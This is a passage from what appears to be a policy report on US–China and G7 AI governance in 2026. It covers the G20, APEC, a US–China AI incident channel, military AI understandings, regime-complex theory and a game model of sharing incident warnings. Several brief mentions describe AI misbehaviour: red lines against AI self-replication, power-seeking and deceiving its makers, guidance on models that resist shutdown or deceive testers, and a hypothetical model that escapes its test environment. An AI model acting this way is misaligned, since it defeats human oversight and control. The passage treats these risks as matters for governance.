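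The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. That makes the report easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept, but also easier to ignore. Negotiators can use it mainly as a shared set of facts that neither government wrote. The panel's next annual report will inform the session in May. Before then, the panel plans shorter briefs, including one on how well different governance instruments work, which could be sensitive if it compares the G7's methods with China's.

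The Security Council also took up AI, on 23 September 2026, the day Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States. Unlike the dialogue and the panel, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Of these, France, the UK and the US belong to the G7, and China and Russia have signed the WAICO agreement. The Council could therefore impose binding limits on AI only if neither the US nor China vetoed them.

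### The G20: agreement on having fewer rules

The G20 includes every G7 member and China, as well as Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, which have also signed the WAICO agreement. In early September 2026, all its members backed the Carolina Principles, which the United States promoted as this year's G20 president. The principles favour innovation, existing regulators over new ones created for AI, and rules that target demonstrated harms instead of hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Ministers also announced two initiatives to support technical training and partnerships between governments and companies.

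The agreement left out data centres' energy use, intellectual property disputes and large-scale automated threats. Taken literally, its preference for addressing demonstrated harms would also leave little room for rules on loss of control. Both sides endorsed the agreement, though Chinese standards-writers and G7 ministers each described loss of control as a danger that autumn.

TechRepublic attributes China's signature to pragmatism. The United States and China compete over open-weight models, and both benefit from light outside rules. The principles also require little change from China. Its internet regulator already polices AI content, so Beijing can keep its current rules and still say that it relies on an existing regulator.

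The principles are more awkward for the EU, which already has an AI law and an office to enforce it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed to weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed and said it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries". A developer arguing against a new European rule can now quote principles that the EU accepted. They do not oblige the EU to change its law, though, because the G20 is as informal as the G7.

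G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and the United States could ask them to endorse what their ministers agreed. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and might well put more emphasis on testing, since it coordinates the institute network.

### APEC in Shenzhen

China hosted APEC in 2026 and scheduled AI meetings for well before the leaders' summit. Its industry ministry was to host the digital and AI ministers on 23 July, and its internet regulator was to hold a high-level forum the next day. Tanner and colleagues list a joint ministerial statement and an "action initiative" on AI development among the results China expected.

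The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. A year earlier, the United States had skipped the leaders' session in South Korea, where Xi promoted WAICO. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Donald Trump attended this time and said the US opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

APEC decides by consensus, so Trump's position makes common safety rules there unlikely, and any commitments would be voluntary. Agreement is easier on AI skills, data and the use of AI in industry, and China had planned July workshops on all three. Vietnam, which belongs to both WAICO and the Friends Group, hosts APEC in 2027.

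### Washington and Beijing, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with support from the internet regulator and the science, industry and planning ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on chips. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects.

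Several Americans doubted China's motives afterwards. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said Beijing had used the talks under Joe Biden mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. The list of Chinese ministries in Geneva suggests her criticism is only partly fair, because the bodies that regulate AI were represented, although diplomats were in charge.

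Six months later, when Biden and Xi met at the APEC summit in Lima, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that this was not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and did not make it conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

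### Mythos and the return to talks

The Trump administration showed little interest in restarting the dialogue until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so that they could fix their systems.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials were sceptical at first, seeing American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that US companies would develop powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and transport networks exposed. That gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and on communication in a crisis.

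When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump was less keen, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

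### Has the new dialogue met?

The United States and China held an AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials at those meetings, in Manhattan on 20 September. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

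Xi and Trump approved the idea during Xi's state visit later that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists three promises on AI: a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same list but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

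Before the next round, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were still due on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met again. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the November round had taken place.

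The incident channel also lacks published rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each government would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

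These gaps could matter on the first day of a crisis. If an American developer found that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment and reached servers in Shanghai, the agreement's public terms would allow the US government to send an alert at once, wait for the company to finish investigating, or keep quiet to avoid revealing what the model could do.

Washington has agreed to a dedicated line with Beijing for AI incidents, but the G7 has not yet set one up among its own members. In October, the G7's digital ministers were still discussing how to share information about incidents. American allies can, however, reach Washington through existing security contacts that China lacks.

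### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

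China's published account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage does not report Trump's reply. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

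If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions, but it may require less of commanders. A commander who spends only a few seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by software is still "involved". An army could also exempt a single drone strike by treating it as minor rather than "major". Both governments could accept this wording without changing how their forces use AI.

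The two militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting also left the arguments over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

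Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Tariffs are already on the agenda.

### Should Washington negotiate from strength or compare notes?

American specialists disagree about what these talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wants narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want a regular exchange between technical experts, separate from the argument over export controls.

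McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, that both the United States and China want to stop terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon, but that Beijing worries more about falling behind. In his view, China was then about eight months behind and believed it could catch up, so it would reject any agreement that constrained its own models and might not keep one it signed. He adds that nobody could verify such an agreement.

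McGuire's remedy is to make catching up look hopeless to China. He estimates that much tighter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would expect Washington to detect any cheating. He compares the present with the years before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons. Within nine months of the crisis, they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. He hopes pressure can change Beijing's mind without a similar scare.

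MacCarthy and Schonander think even a long-term aim of mutual limits is too ambitious for the dialogue. They propose that each side share how it tests for a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would also compare ways of reducing those dangers. Neither would have to give anything up or make its own safety work depend on the other's. Red lines might come later, once the experts had built some trust.

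They read McGuire as treating the talks like an arms control negotiation. That is a little unfair to him, since he tells Trump not to seek an agreement yet. The two plans would look similar in the talks themselves, because both restrict the agenda to safety and exclude export controls. They differ over what Washington should do outside the talks, and over whether an exchange without limits is worth much by itself.

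The events of 2026 give each side some support. Mythos fits McGuire's theory, because a visible American lead in hacking made Beijing more willing to talk. But Beijing was newly interested in crisis communication and best practices, which are closer to the Brookings proposal than to limits on models. The two governments also agreed on the incident channel while China was still trying to catch up.

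Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip though not the company's best, and then in November tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, so the year also doesn't clearly show the effect of pressure. The new rule took effect on the day Xi asked Trump for more coordination on safety, so at least one new restriction did not stop the two governments from talking.

McGuire's argument is weaker on whether Washington is willing to accept limits. In September, Trump repeated his reluctance about guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he rejected global rules. A longer American lead might make Chinese officials more willing to accept mutual limits but give American officials less reason to offer them.

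A weakness of the Brookings plan is that both governments could exchange testing methods for years and still release a dangerous model. The plan also depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials accompanied by technical experts, but the September dialogue took place inside trade talks. That keeps AI close to the officials whom both presidents trust with the relationship, but it also puts AI beside tariffs, where it would be easy to use as a bargaining chip.

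### Scientists who meet without their governments

Chinese and Western researchers have gone into more detail than their leaders. Their best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power without authorisation, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its behaviour.

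Official texts contain similar language, but this doesn't prove that the scientists influenced them. Chinese guidance on AI risk covers models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, though regulators could have taken these examples from published experiments. Xi's demand that AI stay under human control resembles what the scientists had asked for, but diplomats had debated "human control" over autonomous weapons for about a decade before the Beijing meeting.

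The careers of the people involved are better evidence of a connection. Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel, and Yao is a prominent figure in CnAISDA, the Chinese association that meets foreign AI institutes. Scientists who have argued about red lines in private can therefore raise them with officials, who may or may not adopt them. The American and Chinese governments have not published a joint list of things that AI systems must never do.

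### Subjects they return to and subjects they avoid

| Subject | What China and G7 governments have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The nuclear statement of 2024; a broader military understanding in 2026, by Bessent's account | Definitions, and any way to check |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | US-China talks on best practices | A published protocol |
| Serious incidents | A US-China communication channel | Thresholds, staff and a duty to report |
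| Testing before release | Bessent expects the US and China to exchange methods | Shared results or a common standard |
| Growth and skills | The Carolina Principles and related initiatives | Binding commitments |
| Limits on powerful models | Nothing | |
| Chip export controls | Nothing within the AI talks | |
| Cyber operations against each other | Nothing specific to AI | |

The governments repeatedly agree on subjects where each can carry out its part alone, without giving up much or letting anyone inspect its laboratories. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons also serves each government's own interests, whatever the other does.

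The subjects the two governments avoid would all require one side to give up an advantage or trust what it can't verify. Cyber operations are perhaps the hardest. Axios says each country wants the other to show restraint while it tests what its own frontier models can do in an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic accused China of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos. The two governments would find it much easier to agree to keep such tools away from criminals than to agree not to use them on each other.

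MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries could usefully work together on making open-weight models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem. Pressing China to publish fewer of these models would probably end that work, since Chinese companies rely on them to win users abroad. Participants in the July discussion suggested working on something narrower, a joint response when an open-weight model causes an incident. The two governments could use the new channel to give the first warning of such an incident.

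## Does having two tracks help or harm international coordination?

The UN dialogue, the G20's principles and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September belong to neither track. Political scientists call overlapping institutions like these, with no hierarchy among them, a regime complex, and they disagree about how much of a problem it is. For AI, the split has so far done less visible harm than its critics fear, largely because neither track requires much of anyone. The most serious danger is that a warning about a dangerous model may not reach the other side in time. Merging the tracks would not by itself remove that danger.

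### What climate policy suggests

In the best-known study of a regime complex, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) tried to explain why governments had a "loosely-coupled set" of climate regimes instead of a single one. (A regime here means the rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject.) Their 2010 working paper of the same title gives three reasons. First, climate change is several problems, and no single institution suits them all. Second, governments with different interests saw too little gain in a comprehensive deal to justify the concessions it would need. Third, governments that had already invested in one arrangement resisted changing it.

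All three reasons apply to AI. Testing a model for weapons knowledge takes different skills from training officials in Zambia. Neither the US nor China wants limits on its most powerful models. Japan has put years into the Hiroshima process and would rather extend it than start again.

Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex could adapt more easily than a comprehensive treaty, but warned that scattered institutions can also create chaos and give more players a chance to block progress. They proposed six tests, and in 2010 the climate institutions did badly on all of them. The right-hand column below applies the tests to AI.

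| Test | What it asks | The two AI tracks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together and support one another? | Few direct contradictions, but few links either |
| Accountability | Can anyone penalise those who fall short of the standards? | The OECD can remove a company from its website; WAICO has no known sanction |
| Effectiveness | Are the rules suitable, and do most parties follow them? | Little evidence, since nobody verifies companies' answers |
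| Determinacy | Are the rules clear enough to plan investments around? | The Hiroshima code sets no risk thresholds; WAICO has published no rules |
| Sustainability | Would it take a large shock to break the arrangement? | The institute network survived a change of US administration; WAICO is untested |
| Epistemic quality | Do the rules match the science, and can they change with it? | The OECD revised its questionnaire within 16 months, but much of the science is unsettled |

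The results are weakest on accountability and determinacy. This is because each track demands little, and the same weaknesses would exist if there were only one track.

### Is WAICO a challenge to the G7's rules?

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, studied what happens when governments use one international institution to challenge another. They can move a subject to an existing body that suits them better (regime shifting), or they can build a new one (competitive regime creation). Either counts as contested multilateralism if an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition turns to a different one, and the second institution's rules conflict with the first's or significantly modify them.

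WAICO arguably meets the first two conditions, but it does not yet meet the third because it has published no rules. Some Chinese commentators expect it to write them. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by a Chinese research institute, which lists coordinating how countries classify the risks of large models among WAICO's core functions. The published summaries of the treaty don't mention risk classification, so the institute may be describing what it hopes WAICO will do more than what WAICO plans to do. In the same comparison, the institute treats the Hiroshima process as part of an exclusive, US-led approach.

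A challenge of this kind can improve the older institution. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that enforced UN sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the Security Council's terrorism list, because he had been denied a proper defence. That put European enforcement of the whole list at risk. The Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and later made her recommendations harder to overrule. Morse and Keohane report that 26 people had come off the list through her office by 2013, and only three requests had failed.

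The court succeeded because it could credibly stop European states from carrying out the sanctions. WAICO has no similar power over G7 members, who don't need its approval for anything. It could pressure them mainly by attracting countries whose support they want.

### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing whichever institution is most likely to give the result one wants. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note that powerful states do it best, and that the US has led most of the successful cases.

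Patents are the classic example. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger protection abroad, but developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country had one vote. The US and other rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations, where developing countries had to accept the new patent rules or lose the benefits of lower tariffs. The resulting agreement, adopted in 1994, lets governments enforce patent standards through the trade system's disputes procedure.

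The same tactic can also rescue a good idea. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the US vetoed it at the G7 the next year. They took it to the OECD, and it became the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in 2020 with 15 members.

Governments also changed venues in 2025 and 2026. China, which had called for an AI institution within the UN framework, founded one outside it. France and Canada went beyond the G7 to launch the Paris call, and the US used its G20 presidency to win support for light regulation. None of these governments was using one track to avoid a safety rule in the other, and there are currently almost no such rules to avoid. That kind of forum shopping is still only a prediction, but it would become more likely if either track adopted obligations that cost companies money.

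### The cost of attending everything

Each institution has its own meetings, reports and experts. Cihon and colleagues argue that having several institutions burdens poorer governments and civil society groups most, and cite the hundreds of environmental agreements that countries struggle to keep up with.

Kenya's calendar for July 2026 shows how this could happen in AI. The UN held its dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the institute network met in Seoul that month, and WAICO's founders signed their agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Kenya belongs to all three groups. Specialists who can follow a discussion of model testing are scarce everywhere, and each trip takes them away from work at home.

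Extra meetings are a real burden on Kenya and other small states, but nobody appears to have measured how large it is. Duplicate reports would be a heavier burden, but that is only a prediction, since neither track requires governments to file any. A single organisation would reduce travel, although a large one can also have more committees than a small delegation can handle.

### Rules without one of the two leading developers

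No G7 country belongs to WAICO, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the institute network. A Chinese company could not fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire under the OECD's 2025 eligibility rules. One prediction is that these exclusions will cause careful developers to lose business to rivals outside the rules and then become less careful. This effect would be hard to observe at present, because following a voluntary code places so little burden on a company.

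Including every country can also weaken an agreement. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many countries take part (breadth) and how much they promise (depth). The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened it so that the US could join without a Senate vote, and the US later left anyway. Similarly, all the G7 countries and China accepted the G20's Carolina Principles, but these call for less regulation.

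For open-weight models, including more countries probably matters more than having stricter rules. A strict rule in the G7 countries would bind their developers, but anyone there could still download a dangerous model made in China. A smaller group can achieve more with closed models, because a government can act against a company that runs its model on servers in that government's territory.

### When would rivals share a warning?

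A simple model shows why incident warnings are a special problem. Suppose two governments, A and B, each learn of one serious AI incident in every round. Sharing a warning lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because it reveals something about the sender's own AI models. Receiving a warning raises the receiver's payoff by 3. These numbers are invented, but a warning could well help the receiver more than it harms the sender. Each cell below gives A's payoff first.

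| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If they play only once, A does better by withholding no matter what B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B doesn't withhold, and 0 instead of −1 if B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, though each could have had 2 if neither had withheld.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each government shares for as long as the other does, and stops for good after the first failure. Let *d* be the value of the next round compared with the present one, so that at *d* = 0.5 a benefit next round counts half as much as the same benefit now. Sharing in every round is then worth:

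2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2 / (1 − *d*)

A government that withholds gets 3 at once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if:

2 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which means *d* ≥ 1/3

Even fairly impatient governments would meet this condition, as long as each can see what the other does. But if A can't tell that B has withheld a warning, A has no reason to stop sharing. B therefore saves 1 by withholding and loses nothing later, however much it values the future. A is in the same position, so both withhold.

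Silence is also hard to interpret. B may have sent no warning because it had no incident to report. If A treated every month without a warning as a betrayal, it would soon end cooperation with an honest partner.

The governments don't need perfect information, though. Suppose a withheld warning comes to light before the next round with probability *p*, and neither side ever makes a false accusation. Withholding saves 1 but puts all future cooperation at risk, which is worth 2*d* / (1 − *d*). Sharing can last if:

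*p* × 2*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1

If governments value the next round at 0.9 times the current one, a chance of exposure of about 6 per cent is enough. If they value it at 0.5 times, they need a 50 per cent chance. An incident involving an open-weight model may come to light easily, because researchers anywhere can examine the same weights, but a failure inside a laboratory may never be discovered if nobody outside has seen the model.

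The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Unequal stakes.** The government whose companies are ahead may have more to reveal and less to learn. If a warning cost it more than it ever gained from receiving one, it would not share, even with perfect visibility.
- **Companies.** A government can't pass on a warning that its own developers have kept from it.
- **Shared damage.** If an attack on Chinese servers could spread to American ones, warning Beijing would also protect the US. Sharing might then pay even in a single round.
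- **False warnings.** A government could send one to cause alarm or to learn how the other side responds.
- **Catastrophe.** The first serious incident might do so much damage that the value of later rounds hardly mattered.

The model does not depend on how many organisations exist. Two rivals inside a single world body would have the same reason to stay silent about incidents unless that body could inspect laboratories or otherwise expose what they withheld. The G7 has no common incident channel either, even though its members are mostly allies. Joining the tracks would therefore help only if it made silence easier to detect. The new US-China channel would likewise benefit from a published threshold, because a government that kept quiet about an incident above it could not easily claim later that it had seen no need to report.

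The lack of a working channel between the tracks is well documented, but there is little evidence that it has caused harm. The closest evidence is the *Qiushi* essay's claim that conflicting disclosure rules slowed the response to flaws in open-source models, but this claim is too vague to show whether a better link between the tracks would have helped.

### Three possible benefits

The first possible benefit is experimentation. Kerry and colleagues argue that overlapping efforts create natural experiments, in which some approaches succeed and others fail. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, add that different rules can serve the same purpose. They studied 327 documents from APEC, the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC favours testing systems and policies under regulators' supervision,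 while the African Union wants training data that reflects African cultures.

However, this benefit is mostly a prediction so far. Policy documents show what governments intended but not whether the policies worked, and an experiment also needs someone to compare the results. China and the EU now both have rules on labelling AI-generated content that would be good to compare, but neither track appears to have organised a comparison. The UN scientific panel's planned brief on governance instruments could be a start.

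The evidence for resilience is better, but most of it comes from inside the G7 track. The OECD's questionnaire and the institute network both kept going when political support for them weakened.

This does not show that a second, rival track adds resilience. A backup has to be able to do the same job, and WAICO could not take over the institute network's testing. It has no known testing staff, and nine of the network's ten members have not joined it. The US-China talks are a better example of a second route, although they belong to neither track. They produced an incident channel while the G7 was still discussing what it needed.

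The third possible benefit is that rivals will compete to help poorer countries. They had begun to do so before WAICO existed. In the months before the UN adopted its Global Digital Compact in 2024, the US announced a $100 million programme for AI access and training, with $30 million from foreign aid and the rest from companies. China proposed its own capacity-building plan in the same period. In 2026, Xi offered training places in July, and the Quad's money for AI access came in October.

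The offers have multiplied, and countries can accept several of them. Turobov and colleagues find that ASEAN deliberately engages with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once. The rivalry may not have caused this increase, since Japan was already inviting officials for training in March 2026, four months before the WAICO signing. Nobody has yet shown that rivalry improves the help, and donors competing for signatures may prefer many short courses to a few useful ones.

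### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has set up an international organisation alongside a Western-led one before. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends money for projects such as power plants and dams, opened in Beijing in January 2016. The Obama administration had discouraged US allies from joining, but Britain did, and the Government of Canada's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* lists France, Germany and Italy among the 57 founding members. Canada's application in August 2016 left the US and Japan as the only G7 countries outside the bank, according to TXF's *Canada to join China-led AIIB* (2016).

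Canada joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2018 (Trade Commissioner Service, *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*) and committed nearly $1 billion for a stake of about 1 per cent. It halted all government activity at the bank in June 2023, after the bank's Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and accused it of being a tool of Beijing. More than three years later, Canada was still reviewing the matter, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). Guy Saint-Jacques, a former Canadian ambassador to China, considers the bank well managed and in line with international standards. But China has more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that requires a three-quarters majority.

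Within three months of opening, the AIIB signed an agreement to finance projects with the World Bank, the older bank it might have displaced. The World Bank (2016) expected joint projects to make up a sizable share of the roughly $1.2 billion that the AIIB planned to approve that year. The World Bank would prepare and supervise these projects under its own rules on procurement, the environment and social protection, according to IPP Journal's *World Bank and AIIB Sign First Co-Financing Framework Agreement*. A year later, the two banks had financed five projects together and agreed to exchange staff, as Lawder reported in *World Bank Group, China-led AIIB agree to deepen cooperation*.

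The World Bank and the AIIB kept competing even as they cooperated. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) describe AIIB founders as appearing to turn away from some World Bank projects, and examine whether the World Bank tried to keep these countries by rating their completed projects more favourably. If it did, that would be a warning for AI. A generous rating benefits the borrower without making a dam any safer, and two AI tracks competing for members could become lenient about safety in the same way.

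The US also reacted against some of the countries that joined the AIIB. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) found that the American director at the World Bank was more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects for AIIB founders, but only for those politically closer to the US. The State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica and competing initiatives suggests that Kazakhstan could face similar treatment for joining WAICO.

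The AIIB's record may be too hopeful a guide for AI. Five G7 countries joined the bank, but none has joined WAICO. Two lenders can also split the cost of a power plant and apply one lender's rules to the whole project. The World Bank already had written rules to offer, while testers are still working out how to measure the most serious AI risks. The AIIB also has an outside reason to keep up its standards because international agencies rate its credit, whereas nobody rates WAICO.

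Secrecy is another difference, because both lenders can let engineers inspect a dam without giving away a military advantage. A dangerous AI model can also harm countries that had no part in making it, whereas a bad loan mostly hurts the borrower and the people near the project. The comparison works best for training and computing projects, where two organisations could share costs much as the banks did. It is little help in predicting whether rivals would share test results.

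### One central body or a network of networks?

António Guterres and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI. Kerry and colleagues think this is premature. Writing five months before China proposed WAICO, they preferred a "network of networks", in which many institutions work at once and a failure in one does not stop the others.

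Their best example is the G7 itself. Japan proposed a study of AI to G7 digital ministers in 2016, and the work passed to the OECD, which adopted principles in 2019. The G20, which includes China, then used those principles in its own declaration. The idea had spread from a group of rich democracies to China without a central body to coordinate it.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body could better stop institutions from contradicting one another. The treaty protecting the ozone layer, for example, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases and became a problem for the climate. A central body could also influence policy well beyond its own subject. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

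But such bodies take a long time to build. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. At the pace the UN panel estimates, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would double at least 13 times during a negotiation that long. China got 29 signatures on the WAICO agreement in less than a year, but the agreement appears to place almost no obligations on its members.

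Cihon, Maas and Kemp do not choose between the two models, but they worry most about a badly designed central body, which could be hard to reform and could block better efforts. That is a good reason not to merge the G7 and Chinese tracks now, while governments have agreed on little that a merged body could enforce.

The internet, which Kerry and colleagues use as their model for a network, works because all its parts use common protocols and pass traffic to one another. The two AI tracks share some standards and several members, but they have no routine way to pass each other warnings or test results. This weakens the case for a network, because having many institutions provides resilience only where one can reach people another cannot.

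Cihon and colleagues propose judging whether a set of AI institutions is working by monitoring whether the institutions' rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. In late 2026 there is little open conflict between the two tracks' rules and little coordination between the tracks. A US-China channel partly fills the gap on incidents, but it still lacks published thresholds. The researchers suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board regularly review the results, but neither appears to have done so for these two tracks.

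## How could the two tracks be linked?

No government appears to have proposed merging the G7 and Chinese tracks. In 2026, politicians and company executives instead proposed new international bodies, mostly intended for democracies. Smaller links could also connect existing institutions. The options differ mainly in how much each government would have to reveal and how much it would have to trust the other side.

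### Altman's forum

In Évian on 17 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted his proposed forum to set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Two weeks later, he wrote in the Financial Times that the United States should lead the forum, which would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

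One of Altman's models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suggests that China could take part, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both members while they were building up their nuclear arsenals. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters in Évian that the idea was for "the different democratic countries" to work together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, spoke of aligning standards "between the democracies". *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) also quotes him as regretting that no democracy holds second place in the AI race.

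The reward, reliable access to American models, doesn't suit China well either. A country with no frontier developer might accept common rules in return for it, but China has its own models, and the US is unlikely to offer China its best ones. The forum might struggle to provide the promised access even to allies, because the US government controls it. SiliconANGLE reports that by early July, OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners.

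Enforcement is the hardest problem. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. The forum could avoid this problem at first by agreeing only on test methods, which companies are already working on. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to make company practices work across jurisdictions. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where China has a seat, so a method could reach Chinese developers through that committee even if the forum excluded them.

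### Wheeler's condition

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator under Barack Obama, argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer of common standards, but only if governments can enforce them. If compliance is voluntary, he says, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that companies want to avoid conflicting national rules, and that purely technical standards would spare them those rules while letting governments appear to be acting. He wants civil society and governments to help write standards for how companies behave, including how they share access to computing power.

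Wheeler's examples come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. National regulators enforce Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold.

Wheeler is writing about democracies, but China belongs to both the task force and the committee behind Basel III, so it can be a member of bodies that set enforceable standards. An effective penalty is harder to find for AI. Chinese banks need foreign banks, so a financial blacklist is a serious threat, but Washington already restricts the AI chips and models it might threaten to withhold.

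The American government is also unlikely to act as an enforcer, because it just used the G20 to argue against new AI regulators. Wheeler's plan could still work, since Basel III relies on existing regulators. But those regulators would need legal powers over AI developers, and in most G7 countries they have few.

### A technology stability board

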